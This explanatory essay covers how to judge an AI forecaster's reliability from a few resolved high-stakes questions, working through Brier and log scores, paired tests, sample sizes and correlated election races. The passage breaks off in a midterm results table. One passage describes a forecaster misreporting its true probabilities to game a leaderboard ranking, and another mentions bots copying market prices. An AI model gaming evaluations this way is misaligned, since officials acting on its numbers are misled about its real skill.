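# Judging an AI forecaster's reliability from a handful of resolved high-stakes questions

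## What a forecaster's record consists of and how it is scored

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a set research procedure, that answers questions about future events with a probability and reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), asked one such system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The answer, which took five minutes and cost $8, was 7%, with a list of 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and nobody can check before 2040. Until then, the main reason to trust the number is the forecaster's record on earlier questions.

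The evidence that AI systems forecast ordinary questions well is now fairly strong. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) on ForecastBench, a running benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals scored higher than the ten best bots, but by a margin well within chance. The questions officials care about most, on wars, coups and epidemics, rarely resolve, so a system that has made thousands of ordinary forecasts may have only a handful of these.

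### Forecasts, outcomes and an invented record

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event before the outcome is known. The question must be worded precisely enough that people with different views will agree on the answer on a set date. For example, "Will there be a coup?" needs a country, a deadline, a definition of a coup and someone to rule on whether one occurred. A question is resolved once its outcome is recorded, as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's track record consists of all its forecasts on resolved questions, including the inaccurate ones, together with the outcomes.

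A forecaster's record means little without a benchmark forecast, which is a probability for the same question from a market, a crowd or a base rate (the frequency of such events in the past). Alexander points out that the meaning of "it gets 85% of questions right" depends entirely on how hard the questions were; a perfect score on whether the sun will rise shows no skill. The benchmark must also date from the same time as the forecast. Foresight Arena, a test for AI forecasters that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe in *Foresight Arena* (2026), uses the price on the prediction market Polymarket at the moment when forecasts are due, so that neither the price nor the forecast reflects later news.

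The record below is invented for use in calculations. An AI forecaster answered five political questions, and a prediction market priced the same five at the same time. The outcomes are independent, meaning that none of them made any other more or less likely.

| Question | AI | Market | Outcome | AI's squared error | Market's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party wins the legislature | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
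| Incumbent loses | 0.70 | 0.55 | yes | 0.0900 | 0.2025 |
| Ceasefire by a set date | 0.30 | 0.45 | no | 0.0900 | 0.2025 |
| Coup within a year | 0.03 | 0.06 | no | 0.0009 | 0.0036 |
| Referendum passes | 0.60 | 0.70 | no | 0.3600 | 0.4900 |
| Average | | | | 0.110 | 0.188 |

The crudest way to score this five-question record is to count hits, where a hit is a forecast that put more than half the probability on what happened. The AI and the market each have four hits, even though the AI's forecast was closer to the outcome on all five questions. A hit rate misses this difference because it treats 0.55 and 0.95 as the same forecast. It also overstates the skill of anyone who forecasts rare events, since a person who says "no coup" for every country in every year will nearly always be right.

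### What one outcome can show

An outcome can refute a probability only if the probability was 0 or 1. The AI gave the referendum a 0.60 chance of passing, and it failed. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because a 0.60 chance of passing is also a 0.40 chance of failing, and events with a 40% chance happen often. If the coup had taken place, the AI's forecast of 0.03 would have looked much worse, but the outcome still wouldn't have contradicted it, because about 3 in 100 events with that probability do happen.

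*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) asks whether 0.6 is a better prediction than 0.4 when the event occurs. It argues that a probability is the product of a method, not a property of the event, so one should validate the method over a set of predictions.

Even a long set of questions has limits for judging a single forecaster alone. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) recounts Sandroni's 2003 proof that if a test on outcomes is sure to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some algorithm without that knowledge can pass it too, whatever the outcomes. Comparing two forecasters works better, because if they state different probabilities for the same events, they cannot both be right, and over many rounds the outcomes will provide evidence against one of them. In the five-question record, the AI and the market differ on every question,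 by between 0.03 and 0.15, but there is only one outcome to test each disagreement.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, so unlike the hit rate, it depends on the exact probabilities stated. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25. On the five questions, the AI scores 0.110 and the market 0.188. The edge is the benchmark's average Brier score minus the AI's on the same questions, here 0.078, and a positive edge means the AI did better.

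As the table shows, a third of this edge comes from the referendum, where the AI and the market were both on the wrong side and the AI was less wrong. The coup question, presumably the one a foreign ministry would most want answered, supplies less than 1%. The total edge is also suspiciously large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, a gap of 0.02. The invented AI's lead over its market is nearly four times that gap.

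The score goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. (His version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure.) Squaring the error is what does the trick, and the proof is short. Suppose that an event has probability q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

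q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the (p − q)² term of the expected score depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q, so forecasters get their lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from saying 0.7 and 0.30 from claiming certainty. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from saying 0.7 and 0.30 from claiming certainty, and would soon learn to exaggerate.

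A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it states its true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956.

The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the event's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can avoid. It is usually much larger than (p − q)². For example, a forecast of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7 adds 0.01 to an expected score that would otherwise be 0.21. The uncertainty term cancels when the AI is compared with the market on the same question. If b is the market's probability, the AI's expected edge is (b − q)² − (p − q)², which is positive exactly when the AI's probability is closer to q than the market's is.

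The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the AI scores ln 0.9 on the legislature and ln 0.4 on the referendum. This score is also proper. Higher is better and 0 is the best possible, though many authors flip the sign. Its meaning is more direct than the Brier score's. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that when events are independent, adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the total ranks forecasters by the joint probability they gave to everything that happened. That probability is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.97 × 0.4, or 0.171, for the AI and 0.068 for the market. Their average log scores are −0.353 and −0.537.

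Both scores favour the AI here, but they can disagree. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens receives a penalty of 1 on that question under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even on unlimited data. Choosing a score therefore requires deciding which errors matter.

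A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true probabilities, but a forecaster that cares more about coming first may do better by misreporting them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has to answer many questions in 2023 about American politics in 2025. It could pick one winner of the presidential election and answer every other question as though that candidate had won. It would fail completely half the time and do very well the other half, which gives it a much better chance of ranking first than a forecaster that reports its true probabilities.

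### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster's average score does not show calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

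A forecaster can easily have good calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 50% each morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. *On Individual Risk* (2014), which gives this example, treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check" that discredits a forecaster who fails it but proves little about one who passes. Brier's data on 85 rain forecasts show the opposite case. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time; when they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were far too high. A user who knows this history can correct for it by reading "90%" as "about half". The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that statistical correction can always repair calibration, at least in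 principle, but cannot improve discrimination.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, found a way to split the Brier score along these lines. Put forecasts that state the same probability into one group. Then

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, the fraction of the forecast events that happened. It depends only on the questions. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the frequency of events in that group. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and r. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more memorable interpretation of these last two terms. If every stated probability is replaced with the frequency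 in its group, reliability is how much the score improves, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always stating the base rate.

The split is uninformative on five questions. The AI never used the same probability twice, so each group holds one event, with a frequency of 0 or 1, and resolution comes out at its maximum of 0.24. The market also gets 0.24, as would anyone who picked five different probabilities at random. Larger samples have a milder form of the same problem. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split, when computed from a sample, overstates how good a score a forecaster could reach after correction.

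### Three claims that a record might support

Someone who cites the five-question record may be claiming that the AI beats guessing, that it beats the benchmark, or that officials can use its stated probabilities without adjusting them. Each claim needs a different amount of evidence.

Beating a random guesser is easy. A guesser who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 1 has an expected Brier score of 1/3. In a simulation of about 350 forecasts, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found that such a guesser scored 0.139 worse than the market, a gap of about seven standard errors, so a few dozen questions would have been enough to expose it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a language model may simply repeat human forecasts from its training data or search results. It would then beat any guesser but provide no new information to an official who can look up the market price.

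An AI beats the benchmark by being nearer to the truth where the two disagree, which is hard to do by much when the market is busy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect edges of roughly 0.01 to 0.03. They calculate that detecting a true edge of 0.02 takes about 350 independent questions, if the AI and the market typically differ by 0.15, the outcomes are close to even, and the test has an 80% chance of finding the edge at the 5% significance level. An edge of 0.01 takes four times as many questions. An edge of 0.10 would be enormous, and detecting it would still take 14 questions, nearly three times as many as the invented record contains.

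An official who reads "0.03" for a coup and leaves the embassy staff in place is relying on the number itself, so the official needs the forecaster to be calibrated at probabilities near 0.03. Beating the market doesn't ensure this, because a forecaster can do better than the market on discrimination and still overstate its probabilities, as the rain forecasters did. By the same standard of proof, telling a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time takes about 140 forecasts of 70%, and the five-question record has one. Even when a forecaster has been shown to be calibrated, calibration is an average over many forecasts and, as *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) stresses, guarantees nothing about any individual probability. But *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that good calibration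 in the past gives some reason to expect a small error on the next forecast.

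## How much of a score on a few questions is luck

The AI's Brier score of 0.110 on the five questions depended on the outcomes as well as on its forecasts. If the questions had resolved differently, the same forecasts could have scored as well as 0.070 or as badly as 0.618. How far a score on a few questions can differ from a forecaster's long-run average depends on the probabilities the forecaster states.

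### The spread of a single score

As before, q is the event's probability and p the forecaster's. Let X be the outcome, 1 or 0. Because X² equals X, the Brier score is

(p − X)² = p² + (1 − 2p)X.

Only X is random, and its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is q(1 − q). Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

variance of the score = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)².

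When a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 0.9, the event happens nine times in ten, for a score of 0.01, and fails to happen one time in ten, for a score of 0.81. The mean score is 0.09, and the variance is 0.09 × 0.64, or 0.0576, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. The average score over five independent forecasts of this kind has the same mean, but its standard error (the standard deviation of an average) is 0.24/√5, or about 0.11, which is larger than the mean.

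This forecaster cannot score 0.09 on five questions. It has a 59% chance of missing none and scoring 0.01, a 33% chance of missing one and scoring 0.17, and an 8% chance of missing two or more and scoring at least 0.33. A reader who saw a score of 0.01 would probably call the forecaster brilliant, and one who saw 0.33 would call it worse than someone who always says 0.5.

Luck doesn't affect the score of someone who always says 0.5, since the factor (1 − 2p)² is then zero and every score is 0.25. Among calibrated forecasts, luck matters most at probabilities near 0.15 and 0.85, where the standard deviation reaches 0.25.

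If the AI's five probabilities were exactly right, its expected score was 0.156, with a standard error of 0.080. It scored 0.110, so it was somewhat lucky. If the market's prices were exactly right, its expected score was 0.184. It scored 0.188, so its score alone gives no reason to doubt the market.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

Much of the luck in a score is shared by everyone who answered the question. For example, a coup that nobody expected worsens both the AI's score and the market's. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes the shared part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general rule that the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the two scores move together. The paper recommends this paired comparison generally, because it adds precision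 with no drawback.

For the Brier score, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work out the variance exactly. If b is the market's probability, the AI's edge on one question is

(b − X)² − (p − X)² = (b² − p²) − 2(b − p)X.

Again only X is random, so

variance of the edge on one question = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

The question about the legislature shows how much this helps. Suppose that the AI's 0.9 was right and the market said 0.8. If the two had earned their scores on separate questions of this kind, the variances would add up to 0.0576 + 0.0324 = 0.09, and the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.30. On the same question the variance is 0.0036 and the standard deviation 0.06. Pairing therefore does the work of 25 times as many questions. (It helps because both forecasts are on the same side of 0.5. When an outcome helps one forecaster and hurts the other, the difference between them varies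 more, not less.)

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that separate intervals around each forecaster's score are poor at detecting gaps that a paired comparison can find. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models on prediction markets, compares two models only on questions that both answered. Models don't fail to answer at random, and filling in the missing forecasts with 0.5 or a model's average forecast would bias the comparison.

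Pairing does not remove every kind of luck. A language model may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and the procedure in *AIA Forecaster* does not account for this variation. If the model's answers vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variation adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score. This is a small amount, but most advantages of one forecaster over another are also small.

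When p equals b, the variance formula gives zero, because the edge is zero whatever the outcome. Such questions provide no evidence about whether the AI is better than the market, even if it copies the market price on a thousand of them.

Some forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price before they answer, so they may copy it. According to *The Copier Line*, a post from August 2026, 442 of 527 forecasters there scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 in GPT-4.5's forecasts as evidence of copying. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it provides human forecasts to decision-makers, but the possibility of copying still means that the number of questions an AI has answered matters less than how often, and by how much, it departed from the benchmark forecast.

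### How many questions it takes

An edge is easy to detect when it is large compared with its standard error. Averaged over n independent questions, the standard error is 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q))/√n, if the questions are roughly alike. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ask how large n must be for a test at the 5% level to have 80% power. The 5% level means that an AI with no edge would pass the test one time in twenty. Power is the chance that an AI with a real edge passes. The true edge must then be about 2.49 standard errors: 1.645 to reach the bar and another 0.842 to clear it four times in five. Squaring 2.49 gives 6.2, so

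n = 6.2 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / edge².

With even odds and a typical disagreement of 0.15, the number of questions needed is 0.139 divided by the square of the edge, or about 350 for an edge of 0.02 and 1,400 for an edge of 0.01.

The formula treats the edge and the size of the disagreement as separate inputs, but they are closely linked, because the expected edge is (b − q)² − (p − q)². If the AI's probabilities are the true ones, the last term vanishes and the edge is just d², where d is the gap between the AI and the market. Putting d² into the formula gives

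n = 6.2 × 4q(1 − q) / d².

At even odds, an AI whose probabilities are exactly right needs about 275 questions if it differs from the market by 0.15, 618 if it differs by 0.10, and 2,473 if it differs by 0.05. The larger question counts are more realistic because a busy market is seldom consistently wrong by 0.15.

This also changes what the original figures mean. An AI that differs from the market by 0.15 and has an edge of 0.01 has overshot, because the true probability is only 0.11 from the price. An AI that differed by 0.10 and was right would have the same edge and need fewer than half as many questions. The figure of 14 questions for an edge of 0.10 describes an AI that moves much too little from the price, such as one that forecasts 0.24 when the market price is 0.09 and the true probability is 0.50. An AI with the right probabilities would need to differ from the market by 0.32 to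 have that edge, and would need 62 questions to show it.

FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, about what the formula gives for a gap of 0.08. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates a contest between a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and one whose forecasts contain random errors, and finds that even 100 questions are often too few to tell them apart. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 140 resolved forecasts before drawing conclusions about rankings, but by their own formula, 140 is enough only for edges above about 0.03, which is the top of the range they expect.

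Their paper also contains a simulated leaderboard. Its entries are named after real models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the names are placeholders and the numbers don't measure any actual model. The simulation is useful because the true probabilities are known. Three of the simulated forecasters based their answers on those probabilities instead of the market price, and after about 350 questions they had edges of 0.003 to 0.005. Their skill was real, but none of these edges was statistically significant. The best had a p-value of 0.18, meaning that a forecaster with no edge would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, 18% of the time. The test would have been much less sensitive without pairing. The standard error of the leader's edge was 0.0036, about a quarter of what it would have been if the leader and the market had answered different questions.

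When an AI is tested on too few questions, the edges that pass the test are also exaggerated. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, the AI forecasts exactly that, and the market is off by 0.15, which gives the AI a true edge of 0.0225. On 50 questions, the AI has only a 28% chance of passing at the 5% level. To pass, it must show an edge of at least 0.035, more than 1.5 times its true edge. Anyone who hears only about the successes will therefore overestimate the AI's skill.

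*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran into these limits with real forecasts. It compared five ways of organising a team of AI agents on 94 market questions, which makes ten pairs. It used a bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the sample, with repeats, thousands of times to see how much the average difference varies. Seven pairs remained ambiguous. The other three differed at the 5% level under the bootstrap, but a conventional paired t-test on the same scores gave p-values of about 0.08. Since these two standard methods disagreed even with 94 questions, neither deserves much trust with only five.

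### The five-question record against the market

The AI did better than the market on all five questions, which is the best result it could have had. If the market's prices were right, the chance of that was

0.80 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.94 × 0.30 = 0.068.

That 6.8% is the p-value, and it is above the 5% level. Any other set of outcomes would have been less favourable to the AI and given a larger p-value, so no result on these five questions could have shown at the 5% level that the AI was better than this market. A sixth question, with the market's price at 0.55, would have lowered the p-value to 3.8%, but only if the AI had won that one too.

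The AI won on all five questions, but only the referendum was a win against the odds. On the other four, it took the side the market already favoured and gave it a higher probability than the market did, so by the market's own prices it was more likely than not to do better than the market on each. Treating the five wins as coin tosses would put the chance of all five at 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which makes the record look more impressive than it is.

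A paired t-test is even more misleading, with a one-sided p-value of 1.9%. It estimates luck from the spread of the five observed differences, which all happen to be gains, so it misses the losses that the AI risked. On the ceasefire question, the AI beat the market by 0.11 because there was no ceasefire, but it would have trailed by 0.19 if there had been one. The bootstrap has the same flaw and is worse, because any resample of five positive numbers has a positive average, so it would always give 100% confidence that the AI is better.

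If the AI's probabilities were exactly right, its expected edge was 0.013, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the market's, with a standard error of 0.045. In that case, about five-sixths of its observed edge of 0.078 was luck. If the market's probabilities were right, the AI's expected edge was −0.013 and all of the observed edge was luck. The AI's true edge could be near 0.078 only if it was right to disagree with the market and should have disagreed much more.

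A longer record could show that the market's prices are wrong without showing that the AI is better. Suppose the market's price is 0.50, the AI's forecast is 0.65 and the true probability is 0.55. Enough outcomes will show that 0.50 is too low, even though it is closer to the truth than 0.65. Refuting the prices also takes fewer questions. If d is the gap between the two forecasts, the AI's expected edge is −d² if the market is right and d² if the AI is right. The difference between these is twice the difference between d² and no edge, so the test needs only about a quarter as many questions, or roughly 70 instead of 275 when the gap is 0.15. A promoter's claim that a record "beat the market, p < 0.05" may rest only on this easier test.

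These calculations also assume that the number of questions was fixed in advance. An analyst who recalculates the p-value after every outcome, and announces a result the first time it falls below 5%, has many chances to get a false positive. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals for the average difference between two forecasters' scores that remain valid however often the analyst checks them. Its main theorems cover any bounded score, such as the Brier score, but unbounded scores, such as the log score, need separate methods.

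### Brier and log scores in small samples

That distinction matters more with five questions than with five hundred. When forecasts are near even odds, the Brier and log scores behave alike and need about the same number of questions to detect a given gap. They differ when a forecaster gives a probability near 0 or 1 and the outcome goes the other way.

On the five-question record, the AI leads the market by 0.078 on the Brier score and by 0.184 on the average log score. If the coup had happened, both would have done badly on that question, since the AI had given it a probability of 0.03 and the market 0.06. The AI's Brier lead would have shrunk only slightly, to 0.066, but its log score lead would have fallen by nearly four-fifths, to 0.039, because it had given the coup half the market's probability.

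If the AI had said 0.001 and the coup had happened, the AI would still have been ahead of the market on the Brier score but behind on the log score. The Brier penalty for one question is at most 1, and the market's penalty would have been 0.88. On the log score, the AI would have lost more than four times as much on the coup question as it had gained on the other four.

A theorem of Neyman and Pearson shows that, for choosing between two fully specified sets of probabilities, no test at a given error rate has more power than one based on the difference in log scores. The Bayes factors used to update a belief about a forecaster are based on the same difference. The log score also penalizes a forecast of 0.001 much more than one of 0.03 if the event happens, which would probably seem right to an official who withdrew no one from an embassy because the AI said 0.001. But the log score of a short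 record can depend almost entirely on whether one unlikely event occurred. The Brier score is steadier, but it hardly distinguishes 0.03 from 0.001.

### When a test finds no difference

A small sample can also hide a real difference in skill. A 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, summarised by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, compared the combined forecasts of twelve language models with those of a crowd of 925 people and found their accuracy statistically indistinguishable. But the study had only 31 questions, and the number of questions limits how small a difference such a test can detect. With a typical disagreement of 0.15 between forecasts and even odds, 31 questions can reliably detect only an edge of 0.067 or more. On the ForecastBench figures that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov quote, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. Detecting that gap of 0.025 would take about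 220 questions on the same assumptions, so a study of 31 questions would probably have found superforecasters indistinguishable from the public too.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has collected better evidence by comparing AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters who have strong records on the site. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used in spring 2026. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professionals, and took the median of each team's forecasts on each yes-or-no question. It picked the bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared ones. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. To compute the paired log score, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professional team gave it, then multiplies the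 natural logarithm of the result by 100. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.04 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.08 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | below 0.001 |
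| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6 | 0.935 |

The 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average difference in 95% of samples. (The p-values for the first three seasons follow from the intervals, and the interval for summer 2026 follows from the p-value that Wilson reports. For spring 2026, Metaculus published the one-sided value, 0.247.)

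Luck in the draw of questions is very unlikely to explain the bots' improvement. Metaculus based the April–June 2025 result on 93 questions and the spring 2026 result on 99, and the two intervals are far apart. A score of −20 means the bots gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, on a geometric average. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%.

Whether the bots have caught up completely is much less certain. The spring interval reaches down to −4.87. A forecaster would score about that against a perfect opponent if it missed the true probability by 0.15 on every even-odds question, and an error of that size could easily matter to someone acting on the forecast. Metaculus warns readers not to confuse the result with a tie. Counting wins would have favored the professionals, who were ahead on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger.

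The summer result is weaker evidence of a tie than the earlier one, even though the measured gap fell from 1.25 to 0.26. The interval became wider, so larger differences in either direction remain plausible. The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equal, a gap of at least 0.26 would turn up 93.5% of the time. It does not mean that the teams have a 93.5% chance of being equal, and a tiny study of two very different forecasters could easily produce the same p-value. There is also no clear evidence that the bots improved between the two seasons, since Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for the change.

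*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the number of questions in a test with the number needed to detect a gap of the size observed. A test with too few questions could not reliably have detected the gap, but that doesn't mean the two models are equal. The spring 2026 interval implies that the difference between the teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Metaculus had 99 questions, but would have needed about 1,650 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.25 points in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

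To claim equality, someone must first state the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. If the margin were 2 points either way, Metaculus would need about 320 questions with the same spread, even if the measured gap were exactly zero, and more if the outcomes depended on one another.

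## Why an election with hundreds of races tests a forecaster only a few times

The question counts so far apply only if outcomes are independent. On 3 November 2026, Americans filled 435 seats in the House and 35 in the Senate, so anyone who had published a probability for every race soon had 470 resolved questions. These were not 470 independent tests, because the national mood affects every race and the polls can err in the same direction in all of them. How well a forecaster judges the national mood and the polling error will therefore make their forecasts look good or bad in many races at once.

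### Centuries of presidential elections

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, start with the simplest case, one national result every four years. They imagine a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, the record of the website FiveThirtyEight over four presidential elections, and a pundit who tosses a coin. They then calculate how many elections must pass before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more of them correctly. They assume that the forecaster's skill never changes, the pundit knows nothing the forecaster knows, and each election is independent of the last. These assumptions make the answer smaller than it would be in reality.

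After one election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time is ahead of a coin flip with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, behind with probability 0.125, and otherwise tied. The chance of being ahead first passes 95% after 24 elections, which take 96 years at one every four years. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs only 6 elections, but one who is right 55% of the time needs 559, or 2,236 years. Counting ties against the forecaster makes little difference. A conventional test of the 75% forecaster against a hit rate of 50%, at the 5% level with 80% power, would take about 23 elections.

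Grimmer and colleagues also compare Brier scores. In this version, the favourite wins every election with probability 0.89, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. An "oracle" always forecasts 0.89, and a rival always forecasts 0.85. The oracle has the better score only if the favourite has won more than 87% of the elections so far, since 0.87 is the midpoint between the two forecasts. Because the true rate is only two points above that, the oracle needs 647 presidential elections, or 2,588 years, to be ahead with 95% probability.

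(The paper reports identical results for the average absolute error, but this appears to be a mistake. By that measure the oracle leads as soon as the favourite has won more than half the elections, which takes about three. Someone who always says 1 would overtake the oracle just as fast.)

The figure of 2,588 years has little practical importance, because few decisions depend on whether a probability is 0.85 or 0.89. I am more troubled by the 204 years it takes to expose a rival who says 0.75, because that rival puts the chance of an upset at more than twice its true value.

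A presidential election also produces a result in every state, which should make forecasters easier to compare. Grimmer and colleagues tested this by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulating 40,000 sequences of elections from it, including its correlations between states. They then counted how many elections it would take for state-level Brier scores to separate the true model from other published forecasts. It took 14 elections for FiveThirtyEight's own outdated 2016 forecast, 17 for a forecast called The Cycle, 21 for *The Economist*'s and 22 for the betting market PredictIt's. These numbers are far smaller than 647, but even 14 elections contain more than 700 state results.

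The simulation cannot rank the real forecasters, because it assumes that one of them is right. It also reruns the same race, while in reality the parties, polls and voters change, so a ranking would take longer to establish. A better score on the states does not ensure a better forecast of the presidency, which depends on a few large and closely divided states. When the simulation scored forecasts of the electoral vote by squared error instead, it took 302 elections to distinguish *The Economist*'s forecast from the one assumed to be right.

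### The effective number of observations

The reason state results help so little is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster covers N races in one election, the score on each has variance σ², and the scores on any two races have correlation r. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average score = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

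With n independent races, the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of observations is the n that makes these two equal:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

If the correlation between races is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 35 Senate races provide about as much information as 3 independent races, since 35 / (1 + 34 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1. At the same correlation, the 435 House races are equivalent to only about 3.3.

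| Correlation between races | 35 Senate races | 435 House races | Limit for any number of races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 435 | none |
| 0.01 | 26 | 81 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The limit is 1/r. Grimmer and colleagues make the same point with a formula for T elections, which in this notation is

variance = σ²(1 − r)/(NT) + σ²r/T.

Adding races shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can shrink. Using counties or precincts instead doesn't solve this, because forecast errors tend to be similar in neighbouring places, so the correlation rises.

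Nobody knows the right value of r, the correlation between the forecaster's scores on different races. Those scores depend on who wins, and winners are less correlated than vote shares. In evenly matched races, a correlation of 0.45 between errors in vote share produces a correlation of 0.3 between winners. On the other hand, the formula treats all races as equally informative, while most House seats are safe and so provide little information about the forecaster.

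The 2026 Senate races show how a shared polling error can affect several seats at once. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes G. Elliott Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, as saying that Democrats would end up with 54 seats if the polls erred as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but with 50, one short of a majority, if they erred as in recent presidential years. The difference comes from four Republican-held seats where, according to Morris and Marriner's *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (2026), Democrats had only small leads. One polling error could flip all four seats and control of the Senate, so a forecaster who called all four correctly may have been right only about the polling error.

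The strength of a test between two forecasters also depends on which way they disagree in each race. Suppose an AI gives the Democrats a better chance than the market does in all 35 Senate races. A national swing then makes the AI beat the market nearly everywhere or lose nearly everywhere, and with a correlation r of 0.3 between races, the 35 races count for about 3 independent ones. If the AI is instead higher than the market in 18 races and lower in 17, by equal amounts, a swing helps it in about as many races as it hurts. These effects mostly cancel, and the 35 races count for about 49 independent ones. An AI that simply leans towards one party therefore gets a much weaker test than one that disagrees with the market in both directions.

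### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 255 to 260 seats in the House. Two days later, in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, Morris (2026) graded his own site's final forecasts alongside those of its competitors and two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. The probabilities are for Democratic control.

| Forecaster | House | Brier score, House | Senate |
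|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% |
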